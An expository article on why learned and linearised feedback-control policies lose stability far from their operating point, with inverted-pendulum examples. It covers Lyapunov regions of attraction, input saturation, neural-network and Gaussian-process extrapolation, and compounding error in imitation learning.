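# Why learned control policies fail far from their training region, and how input limits bound safe operation

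## What does it mean for a policy to be safe only near its operating point?

Feedback control keeps a physical system in a desired condition by measuring its behavior and adjusting its actuators in response. Aircraft autopilots and robots that balance on two wheels both work this way. Engineers have traditionally written a mathematical model of the system and derived the controller from it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews a newer approach, in which recorded data supply part or all of the model, or the controller itself.

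Under either approach, a design often starts from an operating point, which is the single condition the system should hold, and a model of the system that is accurate for small departures from that point. The resulting controller may hold the system there very well but fail to bring it back after one large disturbance. Such a controller is safe only near its operating point, meaning that the system returns to that point from a certain set of starting conditions but may not return from conditions outside the set.

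### The pendulum and its vocabulary

A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at the hinge below. It has stayed in use while the methods around it have changed. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), a study of neural-network controllers, includes one whose motor can deliver at most 6.0 newton-metres. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the motion of the pendulum as

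ml²ψ″ = mgl sin ψ − λψ′ + u.

ψ is the rod's angle from upright, ψ′ is the rate at which that angle changes, and ψ″ is the angular acceleration. The weight has mass m, the rod has length l, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The coefficient λ measures friction, and u is the torque from the motor. The left side is the pendulum's moment of inertia, ml², times its angular acceleration. The right side is the total torque from gravity, friction and the motor. Gravity pulls the rod further towards whichever side it leans, friction opposes the motion, and the motor can push either way.

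The *state* of the pendulum is the pair (ψ, ψ′). Both numbers are needed because a rod leaning five degrees will move differently if it is swinging upwards than if it is falling. The *input* is the torque u. The *plant* is the pendulum and its motor, without any rule for running the motor. A *policy* is such a rule, and it maps each state to an input. A simple policy is u = −k₁ψ − k₂ψ′, with k₁ and k₂ positive, which pushes against both the lean and the swing. The plant and policy together form the *closed loop*. Since a computer usually runs the policy in short time steps, many authors write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state. Replacing u(t) with π(x(t)), where π is the policy, gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

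The operating point is the upright position at rest, ψ = 0 and ψ′ = 0, which is the origin of the state space. A real motor has an *input limit*, the maximum torque it can deliver. If the policy commands more torque than that, the motor saturates, meaning it delivers only its maximum.

With the motor off, the upright position is still an equilibrium, since gravity exerts no torque on a perfectly vertical rod, but the slightest lean grows. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same pendulum, set the mass at 0.15 kg, the length at 0.5 m and the friction coefficient at 0.05 N·m·s per radian. For those values, the equation implies that a small lean soon grows about 2.7-fold every quarter of a second. Control engineers call a direction of such growth an *unstable mode*. The policy has to counteract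 this growth for as long as the pendulum is to stand.

### Why stability is a local property

An operating point is *stable* under a policy if a state that starts close enough to the point stays close to it. It is *asymptotically stable* if the state also converges to the point. Formally, Schoellig and colleagues require a radius r > 0 such that, for every starting state within r of the operating point, the distance to that point stays below a bound that shrinks to zero with time.

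The definition does not specify how large r must be. One policy may recover the pendulum from leans of up to one degree and another from leans of up to twenty, but the upright position is asymptotically stable under both. Engineers often check stability by replacing the plant with its linearisation, the straight-line approximation at the operating point, and confirming that small deviations decay to zero. This shows that a suitable r exists, but not how large it is.

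Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives a one-dimensional example that is simple enough to work by hand:

x′ = −x + x³.

The system returns to zero only from starting values between −1 and 1. Its linearisation does not show this limit, because the cubic term is negligible near zero, leaving x′ = −x, which decays to zero from any starting value. At x = 0.9 the true rate of change is −0.17, so the state falls back towards zero, while at x = 1.1 it is +0.23 and the state grows without bound.

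Input limits can produce a boundary of this kind even when the plant is linear. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) treats an unstable linear plant under a linear policy. Without an actuator limit, a stable closed loop would return every starting state to the origin. With saturation, only some starting states return, and engineers have to estimate which ones.

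### Regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

The *region of attraction* of a policy is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the operating point. In Tedrake's example, it is the interval between −1 and 1. For the pendulum, it is a region of the ψ–ψ′ plane, and its shape depends on both the policy and the plant.

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as keeping the state inside the region of attraction. Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, likewise keep the state inside the region of attraction of a stabilising policy while they collect data. Schoellig and colleagues separate stability, which concerns convergence, from safety, which means never violating a constraint. A pendulum that hits a wall on its way back to upright is stable but has violated a constraint. Stability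 and safety both rest on the idea of an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside.

Simulation can show that one starting state returns to the operating point, but not that every state in a region does, because a region contains infinitely many states. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this problem, which a hanging pendulum illustrates. Friction drains the pendulum's total energy, kinetic plus potential, at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times the square of the angular velocity. Since the energy never rises and the pendulum cannot stay motionless anywhere except at an equilibrium, we can conclude that it must end at rest without solving the equation of motion.

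The balanced pendulum needs a substitute for energy, because its motor can add energy as well as remove it. A *Lyapunov function* V is such a substitute. It assigns a number to every state, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along the motion of the closed loop. The set of all states where V is at or below a chosen value c is a *sublevel set*. The central theorem of the subject concerns these sets:

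Suppose a sublevel set of V is bounded, and V decreases along the closed-loop trajectories at every state in the set except the origin. Then the set is invariant, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the origin.

In discrete time, the condition to check is V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x). Berkenkamp and colleagues call any set that satisfies this condition "a region of attraction". Tedrake uses the term for the largest set of states that return to the operating point, which contains any set that satisfies the condition.

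V is like the height of a landscape above the plane of angles and angular velocities, with a bowl around the origin. The sublevel set is the region of the plane where the bowl is no higher than c. If the closed loop moves downhill from every point in this region except the origin, a state that starts there can never leave and must end at the bottom of the bowl.

The Lyapunov function V must decrease at every state where its value is below a chosen level, except the operating point itself. Selecting only the states where V decreases is not enough, because a trajectory from one of them can later reach a state where V increases. Engineers who have a suitable V therefore look for the highest level that meets this condition.

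For the one-dimensional example, Tedrake takes V = ½x². Its rate of change, x·x′ = −x² + x⁴, is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero, so the argument recovers the whole region of attraction. Such an exact match is unusual. If the engineer knows only that the coefficient of the cubic term is between 3/4 and 3/2, the same V must decrease for every coefficient in that range, and the verified interval shrinks to about ±0.82. If the actual coefficient is 1, states between 0.82 and 1 still return to zero, but this argument no longer proves it.

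### Three nested sets

A *verified region* is a set of states that someone has proved, under stated assumptions, to lie inside the region of attraction. The interval of ±0.82 is a verified region inside a true region of attraction of ±1. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural-network controller that holds an iron ball at a set height and whose actual region of attraction is also larger than the theory guarantees. A state outside the verified region may therefore be harmless, even though the proof does not cover it.

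The verified region also differs from the *training region*, the part of the state space that the data or the model covered. The 2026 study of neural controllers for the 6.0 newton-metre pendulum starts from the training region and tests successive rings around it, enlarging the verified region as long as the rings pass.

Any policy's region of attraction lies within a larger set that depends only on the plant and its actuators. Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, define this *null controllable region* as the set of all states that bounded controls can steer to the origin. It is also called the recoverable region or the controllability domain. It includes states for which an engineer could find the necessary inputs only with perfect knowledge of the plant.

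The three sets fit inside one another:

verified region ⊆ region of attraction of the policy ⊆ null controllable region.

*Ball on a Beam* (Aoustin and Formal'skii, 2010) states the second inclusion for any policy that respects the input limit. It holds because, if a policy brings a state back, the inputs it issued on the way are themselves a sequence that works. This argument leaves a small technical gap, since a policy usually gets ever closer to the origin without reaching it, whereas Hu and Lin's definition requires arrival in finite time. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) proves that the two requirements are met by the same states for controllable linear plants, those that unlimited inputs could steer from any state to any other.

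The first inclusion is more fragile because it holds only if the proof's assumptions do. In the 2016 pendulum study, Berkenkamp and colleagues computed a region from a linear model that left out friction and underestimated the mass by 0.05 kg. The calculation was correct for that model, but the region was larger than the true region of attraction of the simulated "real" pendulum, so it included states from which that pendulum would fall.

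### The problem as stated in 2017, and three causes of failure

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) describe the problem in a way that applies to both learned and conventionally designed policies. They split the plant into a known prior model and an unknown error, and assume an initial policy that makes the origin asymptotically stable within a small set of states. An engineer could design such a policy on the prior model, they write, "since most models are locally accurate but deteriorate in quality as state magnitude increases". They assume this about models and do not measure it. They add that the policy is explicitly not safe to use in the rest of the state space. "Not safe" should be read as "not guaranteed to be safe", since the system may well return to the origin from some states just outside the small set.

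They also name input limits as a second obstacle. In the caption to their illustrative example they write that "due to input constraints, the system becomes unstable for large states", and in their pendulum test the torque limit means that the rod necessarily falls beyond a certain angle. The initial policy in that test, however, has a small region of attraction because its model has too low a mass and no friction, which makes the policy push too weakly. The paper's method is a way to learn more about the plant safely, which can correct the weak push but can't raise the motor's maximum torque.

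A fall from a state far from the operating point can have different causes. The model or the policy may be wrong there. For example, a policy that cancels gravity by assuming the weight is 0.10 kg supplies only two thirds of the torque needed for a weight of 0.15 kg, and the shortfall in newton-metres grows as the rod leans towards the horizontal.

Errors can also accumulate. A policy may be nearly right at each state, but every small mistake alters the next state, and a run of them can carry the system to states that the training data never covered. Feedback often prevents this. For closed loops that are input-to-state stable, Schoellig and colleagues bound the distance from the operating point by a term that fades with time plus a term set by the largest disturbance, so small errors leave only a small offset. This bound, too, may hold only near the operating point.

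The remaining cause is the input limit. In a published lecture on dangerous unstable plants, Stein (2003) lists as a basic fact that a controller with limited input cannot stabilise an unstable system from every state. Engineers must therefore check that the worst expected disturbance does not push the closed loop out of its region of attraction.

If a policy knew the plant exactly and chose the best available input at every state, only the input limit would still bound its region of attraction. That limit sets the boundary of the null controllable region, and wrong models and accumulated errors shrink the policy's region of attraction within it. In some simple cases, a policy can reach that boundary. For a ball rolling on a straight motor-driven beam, which has one unstable mode, Aoustin and Formal'skii construct a policy whose region of attraction, in the linearised model, is the whole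 null controllable region. No other policy could bring that model back from a state outside this region under the same limit on motor voltage.

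## Why do models and policies fitted near an operating point lose accuracy as the state grows?

A model fitted near an operating point matches the plant there. Farther out, calculus gives the size of a linearised model's error, while the error of a model learned from data depends on where the data lie and what kind of function the engineer fitted to them.

### The error of a linearised model

For a smooth function f of one variable, Taylor's theorem gives the gap between the curve and its tangent at the operating point:

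f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ½f″(ξ)x²,

where ξ is some point between 0 and x. The first two terms are the linear model and the third is its error, called the remainder. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size over the range of interest, the error is at most ½Mx², so doubling the distance quadruples the bound. The same holds for several state variables, with x² replaced by the squared distance from the operating point.

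For the pendulum, the curved term is the gravity torque, mgl sin ψ, which the linear model replaces with mglψ. A lean to the left produces the same torque as an equal lean to the right, with the opposite sign. This symmetry removes the squared term from the expansion about upright, leaving

sin ψ = ψ − ψ³/6 + …

The error near upright therefore grows with the cube of the angle.

| Lean | ψ (radians) | sin ψ | Excess of ψ over sin ψ | cos ψ |
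|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.5% | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.524 | 0.500 | 4.7% | 0.87 |
| 60° | 1.047 | 0.866 | 21% | 0.50 |
| 90° | 1.571 | 1.000 | 57% | 0 |

From 10° to 30°, the torque error grows about 27-fold (three cubed), but the percentage error grows only about ninefold because the torque also grows.

The squared term returns if the dynamics are not symmetric about the operating point. Suppose the motor has to hold the rod at a lean of 30°. A linear model fitted there is wrong by 0.0020mgl when the rod leans 5° further and by 0.0084mgl at 10° further, roughly four times as much. A model fitted at upright is wrong by only 0.0009mgl when the rod leans 10°.

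A model error does not always harm the policy. The linear model overstates the torque from gravity, so a policy strong enough to overcome mglψ can also overcome the actual torque, mgl sin ψ. With a motor at the hinge and no input limit, u = −k₁ψ − k₂ψ′ brings the rod upright from any lean if k₁ is greater than mgl, even though the linear model overstates the torque by 57% at 90°.

### When the input loses its effect

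A pendulum balanced on a cart is less forgiving. It has no motor at the hinge. The motor drives the cart along a track, and the cart rights the rod by accelerating towards the side on which it leans. For a weight on a light rod, the motion is

lψ″ = g sin ψ − a cos ψ,

where a is the acceleration of the cart. The cosine appears because only the part of the cart's acceleration that is perpendicular to the rod can turn it. At 60° the same acceleration has half the effect it has at upright, and at 90° it has none.

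To stop the rod from falling further, the cart needs an acceleration of g tan ψ. The linear model sets cos ψ to 1 and sin ψ to ψ, which puts the requirement at gψ. The true requirement is 10% higher at 30° and 65% higher at 60°. A policy that commands a = 1.5gψ exceeds the linear model's requirement by 50%, so according to that model, the rod starts back towards upright from any angle. In the full equation, 1.5ψ is smaller than tan ψ beyond about 55°, so a rod released from rest at a greater lean keeps falling, even if the cart can deliver any acceleration the policy commands.

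### Policies learned on a linear model and on a detailed one

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of using a simplified model on a plant of this kind. Their laboratory cart weighs 0.94 kg and carries a 0.23 kg pendulum, and its motor accepts between −10 and +10 volts. Their detailed "lab model" includes friction and the inertia of the motor. In this model, as the pendulum tilts, the effect of the voltage on it falls slightly faster than the cosine of its angle from upright, to about 45% of the upright value at 60°.

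The policy was a small neural network that took the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and angular velocity, and returned a voltage. Xu and Tran trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries inputs in simulation and adjusts the policy towards those that earn more reward. Each training run started with all four state variables within ±0.08 of zero and ended as soon as the cart moved more than 0.2 m from the centre or the rod leaned more than 0.2 radians (about 11.5°). They trained one policy on the lab model and another on a linear model, and stopped training each one when it could balance the rod for nearly 20 seconds.

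They then simulated the policies for 40 seconds from each of 80,979 starting states. A run counted as a success if the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre for the whole run and the rod stayed within 0.05 radians of upright for the final second.

| Policy learned on | Simulated on | Successful starts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
| Linear model | Lab model | 16,318 | 20% |
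| Lab model | Lab model | 46,178 | 57% |

The fall from 33% to 20% is the clearest result, because only the simulated plant changed. The gap between 20% and 57% also reflects differences between the two policies, since the first scored only 33% on the model it was trained on. The percentages depend on how Xu and Tran chose the starting states. They first sampled a box that allowed speeds up to 10 m/s and 10 radians per second, then sampled more densely around starts that had already succeeded. The percentages therefore compare the policies on one set of starts and do not measure the size of any region of attraction. The limit on cart travel also excludes runs in which the rod recovered but the cart travelled too far.

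In five runs on the real apparatus, with nobody disturbing the rod, the policy from the linear model failed to keep the rod up three times and shook the cart constantly the other two. The policy from the lab model balanced the rod and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14°.

At 0.2 radians, sin ψ differs from ψ by 0.7% and cos ψ is still 0.98, so curvature cannot explain failures this close to upright. The linear model also left out friction, and after a sensitivity analysis Xu and Tran named the missing friction on the cart as a likely main cause. With their parameter values, that friction accounts for about two fifths of the drag on a moving cart, and the motor accounts for the rest. Because it left out this friction, their linear model was not the true tangent to the lab model. The omitted drag grows in proportion to speed, so the error has a first-order term in the distance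 from the operating point, and Taylor's remainder does not bound it.

### What neural networks do beyond their data

An engineer who has recordings of the plant can fit a nonlinear model to them instead of using a tangent. Many such models, and both of Xu and Tran's policies, are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions and applies a separate linear formula, plus a constant, in each.

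Inside the training region, the network approximates a curve with many short straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the error of a piece that meets the curve at both ends as about h²|f″|/8, where h is the length of the piece. This is again curvature times distance squared, but the distance is now h, which can be short. The training data determine where the pieces go. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a network limited to twelve bends, raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error about eightfold, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

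Outside the training region, there are no data to make the network fit another bend, so the last piece continues in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. They also trained networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the data. In every case, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

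Suppose a network has learned sin ψ perfectly for pendulum leans up to 30°. The slope of the sine there is 0.87. Continuing along that slope, the network predicts about 1.41 at 90°, where the true value is 1. This is 41% too high, though closer than the 1.57 given by the upright tangent. At 180°, where the rod hangs straight down and gravity exerts no torque, the network predicts about 2.8. A ReLU policy also extends linearly, so far outside the training region it acts as a linear policy with gains that training never tested there.

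How a network fails outside its training range depends partly on its activation function. Rocha and colleagues trained three kinds of network to approximate x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. The sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because the output of a sigmoid unit levels off. The network of GELU units, which are a smooth relative of the ReLU, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

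### What Gaussian processes do beyond their data

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction together with a standard deviation. The engineer supplies a prior mean, which is the prediction before any data, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two states are related. Control engineers often use the process to learn only a correction to a nominal model, with a prior mean of zero. Schoellig and colleagues write the predicted correction at a new state z as

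μ(z) = K_zᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹Γ,

and its variance as

κ(z, z) − K_zᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹K_z.

Γ holds the corrections observed in the data, Σ describes the measurement noise, and κ is the kernel. K holds the kernel values between pairs of data points, and K_z holds the values between the data points and z.

The common squared-exponential kernel falls off as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two states and ℓ is a chosen length scale. Far from the data, every entry of K_z approaches zero, so the correction vanishes and the variance returns to its prior value, κ(z, z). With a single noise-free measurement, 61% of the observed correction remains at a distance of ℓ, 14% at 2ℓ and 1% at 3ℓ. The standard deviation at those distances is 80%, 99% and almost 100% of its prior value.

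*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates this return to the mean with fifteen noisy samples of a sloping wave. Far outside the sampled range, the prediction returns to zero although the true function keeps rising. Extrapolating usefully there would require a nonzero prior mean or a kernel that relates distant points. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) calls Gaussian processes with the squared-exponential kernel "simply smoothing devices" and proposes kernels that can continue a pattern.

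If the nominal model is a linearised pendulum, returning to the prior mean restores the linearisation and its cubic error. The reported standard deviation rises, which gives a useful warning, but the true error can exceed the ceiling that the engineer chose for it or estimated from nearby data. The relevance vector machine, a related method that builds its prediction from bump-shaped functions centred on data points, lacks even that warning. Its variance can shrink to zero far from the data, as *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) shows.

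### Why a low training error is no evidence about missing states

Training usually minimises the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and measurement over the recorded states. States outside the recording do not affect this average, so two models that agree at every recorded state have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. Testing on held-out recordings from the same region does not measure the error outside it.

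Over leans spread evenly between −10° and 10°, the tangent to the sine at upright has a root-mean-square error of 0.0003mgl. At 90° its error is 0.57mgl, about 1,700 times as large. Training on data from a working controller makes the problem worse, because a policy that balances well keeps the rod near upright, so the data contain few large leans.

A network that fits its training data better can extrapolate worse. In another test, Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at 2.2 to 4. Replacing ReLUs with sine units cut the training error by one to two orders of magnitude. But the sine networks' error beyond the training data was still at least 1.1, although the function's values only range from −1 to 1. The network with the best fit was one of the worst extrapolators. Similarly, Xu and Tran's two policies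 had met the same training target before one failed on the apparatus.

### Whether neural networks report high uncertainty far out

A model that extrapolates badly would be less dangerous if its uncertainty estimate were high wherever its predictions were poor. An ordinary network returns only a prediction, so engineers often train an ensemble of several networks and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Classifiers do return a confidence, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that for ReLU classifiers this confidence is almost always high far from the data.

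Ensembles sometimes give useful uncertainty estimates outside their training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared three neural-network methods with a Gaussian process on a model of turbulent flow. An ensemble of 40 networks gave sensible uncertainty estimates outside the training data, with much less computation than the Gaussian process. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined an ensemble that predicts the motion of a simulated running robot from its physical state. From unfamiliar starting states, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and its reported uncertainty was high.

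Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues found the opposite in a more systematic test, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025). They trained networks to predict the energy of carbon crystals, then compressed or stretched the crystals step by step beyond the training data. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways. The spread of predictions within the ensembles rose a little at first, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A different network architecture gave similar results.

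Part of the reason may be that members of an ensemble extrapolate in the same way. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At unseen distances, the spread of their predictions was only 9% of the error, because every network continued in a straight line in much the same direction. The networks agreed because they shared a design, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

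A further difficulty with networks that work from camera images is that their predictions can agree even when they are wrong. Berger and colleagues also studied models that compress images into an internal state and predict how that state evolves. Over long predictions, the internal state tended to drift back to familiar regions, where the ensemble agreed, even as it departed from the true motion. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict how a robot pushes a block. Making the floor slippery raised the prediction error 2.8-fold but reduced the disagreement between the networks by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the motion, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did.

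Good calibration inside the training region does not guarantee good calibration outside it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) fitted the same one-dimensional data with four methods, including a Gaussian process and an ensemble. The methods gave similar predictions and uncertainty bands where there were data, but visibly different ones beyond the data. Low reported uncertainty at a large state is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate there. High reported uncertainty is still worth acting on, though it may be a false alarm.

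### Does accuracy always fall with distance?

Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that most models become less accurate as the state grows. This is true of the linearised pendulum, because the gap between the lean angle ψ and sin ψ grows as the pendulum leans further. Learned models need not follow this rule, because a state far from the operating point can still be close to the training data.

A model can be accurate at large states if its training data include them, and inaccurate near the operating point if the data have a gap there. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) trains ReLU policies for a cart and pendulum, both to balance the rod and to swing it up from hanging straight down, 180° from upright. The training region for a swing-up policy therefore includes large angles.

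A policy can also perform differently at two states equally far from the operating point. Xu and Tran's better policy restored the rod much faster after taps in one direction than in the other, although the plant is symmetric. They note that the network had not learned this symmetry. The policy also recovered from some taps that took the rod outside the training region, including one of 14°, although every training run ended at 11.5°.

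How well a model extrapolates depends as much on its structure as on its data. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network can learn a linear function correctly at every distance, given enough data covering all directions from the origin. The network then continues in a straight line beyond its data, which matches the function. In their experiments, networks trained on data from only some directions extrapolated badly even though the function was linear.

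In an example from Schoellig and colleagues, a car measures the height of wavy ground except along one stretch. A model built from waves of the right frequency predicts the missing stretch accurately, whereas a Gaussian process without knowledge of the frequency gives a less certain prediction there. Either method can be both wrong and overconfident if it uses the wrong waves or a badly chosen kernel setting.

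Physical knowledge can also keep the relative error of a pendulum model from growing with angle. If the model contains mgl sin ψ and only mgl must be estimated from data, a 2% error in that estimate gives a 2% error in the gravity torque at every angle. Data from small leans are enough to estimate mgl. The error of the tangent approximation, by contrast, grows from 0.5% to 57%.

The form of the equations need not be fully known beforehand. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) describes a network that searches for a formula, and tests it on the equations of a pendulum over ranges 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the training range. Support vector regression, a standard method used for comparison, failed badly on the wider range. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) extends the approach to a cart and pendulum, and uses the learned equations to plan how to swing the pendulum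 up.

Such a search succeeds only if it has the right operations to work with. Rocha and colleagues searched for sin(x² + y²) by combining simple operations into formulas, and recovered the function exactly from the data at distances of 1 to 2.2. When they removed the sine from the list of operations, the search returned a wrong formula. The leading candidates fitted the training data almost equally well, but none fitted it closely.

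## How do small action errors carry a system out of its training region?

In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert, which may be an existing controller or a person steering a robot. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records the expert's states and inputs and fits a policy to return the expert's input at each recorded state. Papers on the subject usually call the inputs actions.

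Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, because the policy's actions influence which states it reaches next. Small errors can therefore carry the system into states outside the expert's data, and later errors there may be larger. Researchers call this growth *compounding error*.

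### A scalar example

Let d be the system's deviation from the expert's path in one direction, and suppose that

d(t+1) = 1.2d(t) + u(t).

Without any input, the deviation d grows by 20% per step. The expert applies the input u = −0.3d, so the deviation shrinks by 10% per step.

If a copy of the expert has the right slope but a constant error of 0.01, the deviation follows d(t+1) = 0.9d(t) + 0.01. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.065 after ten steps and settles at 0.1, ten times the error. It stops growing there because feedback removes as much deviation at each step as the error adds.

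If the copied slope is −0.15 instead of −0.3, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05. A deviation of 0.01 then doubles about every 14 steps and grows to about 1.3 in 100 steps, even if the policy has no other error.

The training data may not show that the slope is wrong. If the expert never deviated in this direction, every recording has d = 0 and u = 0, and the policy u = −kd fits those recordings perfectly for any k. The learned slope then depends on how the fitted function extrapolates.

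### Discrete choices and DAgger

Early theory dealt with discrete choices, where each action is either right or wrong. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly at a fraction ε of the expert's states. After its first mistake, it may reach states the training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. In a task of T steps, the first mistake has a probability of at most ε at each step and results in at most T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this quadratic form.

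Ross, Gordon and Bagnell later developed DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). DAgger collects data at the states the learner itself reaches. The learned policy runs on the system, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state visited. The learner adds these examples to the training data, retrains and repeats the cycle. In the scalar example, the first run would produce some nonzero deviations, and the expert's actions at those states would reveal the slope of −0.3.

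Ross and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, this procedure finds a policy that performs well on the states that policy produces. The method requires repeated access to the expert, and an unfinished policy that still makes mistakes has to run on the plant.

### Continuous inputs

Quadratic growth is mild compared with the exponential growth in the scalar example. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain why the discrete results do not carry over to continuous inputs. Those results require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can often estimate a motor torque very closely, but it will almost never reproduce the exact number, so by the discrete standard it is wrong at almost every step.

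The plant is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where f is smooth and deterministic but unknown to the learner. A smooth, deterministic expert provides n demonstrations of H steps each. The learner must produce a policy from these demonstrations without running the plant or consulting the expert again.

Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much larger a policy's execution error can be than its training error. The *training error* is the difference between the policy's inputs and the expert's at states on the expert's path. The *execution error* is the extra cost when the policy runs the plant.

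They also assume a strong form of stability. For any two starting states and any two input sequences, the resulting trajectories must satisfy

‖x(t+1) − x̃(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x̃(1)‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − ũ(k)‖,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t, C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of any disturbance, whether to the starting state or to an input, therefore fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues require this both of the plant on its own and of the plant under the expert's feedback.

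If the plant under the *learned* policy also satisfies the condition, the execution error is at most (2 + L)C/(1 − ρ) times the training error, where L is the policy's steepest slope. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is the tenfold amplification in the scalar example, where ρ = 0.9. The error can grow exponentially only if the learned policy makes a stable plant unstable.

### Two plants that the data cannot distinguish

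The proof that this can happen uses a pair of plants with two state variables. With one choice of the paper's parameter, plant A is

next x₁ = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
next x₂ = −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂

and plant B is

next x₁ = −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + u₂.

Both plants return to the origin without any input. In plant A, x₁ would grow by 25% per step on its own, but a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back.

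In plant A, the expert applies u₁ = −1.25x₁ − 0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0.375x₁. In plant B, the expert applies u₁ = 0.9375x₁ − 0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each expert brings x₁ to zero in one step and halves x₂. If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, the recordings from the two plants are identical and don't show how either expert responds to x₁.

A learner that copies the recordings will apply −0.375x₂, which cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. In plant A, that effect kept x₁ under control. The learner must replace it with its own feedback, u₁ = ax₁, but has to guess the slope a. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and plant B only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges do not overlap, so any slope makes at least one plant unstable. The best compromise is about −0.16, which makes x₁ grow by about 9% per step in both.

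The proof also requires x₁ to move away from zero, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of starting states where the expert must compute a complicated nonlinear function to send the system exactly to the origin. The learner can only approximate this function from a finite number of demonstrations, so it sends the system slightly off the origin in the x₁ direction. The learner has to guess the feedback there, and on one of the two plants the small error grows exponentially.

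### The lower bounds

The main theorem applies to what the paper calls simple policies. These are smooth, depend only on the current state, and are either deterministic or add random noise whose distribution is the same at every state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of stable plants and experts on which a suitable algorithm can reduce the training error to about ε_n = n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of variables in the nonlinear function and s measures its smoothness. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one plant in the family gives

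execution error ≥ c · min(1.05ᴴε_n, 1/(ML²)),

where c is a constant, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy.

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If s = k, doubling the number of demonstrations halves ε_n, but extending the task by 14 steps cancels the gain. The second term in the minimum caps the bound, and the cap is lower for policies that can bend more sharply.

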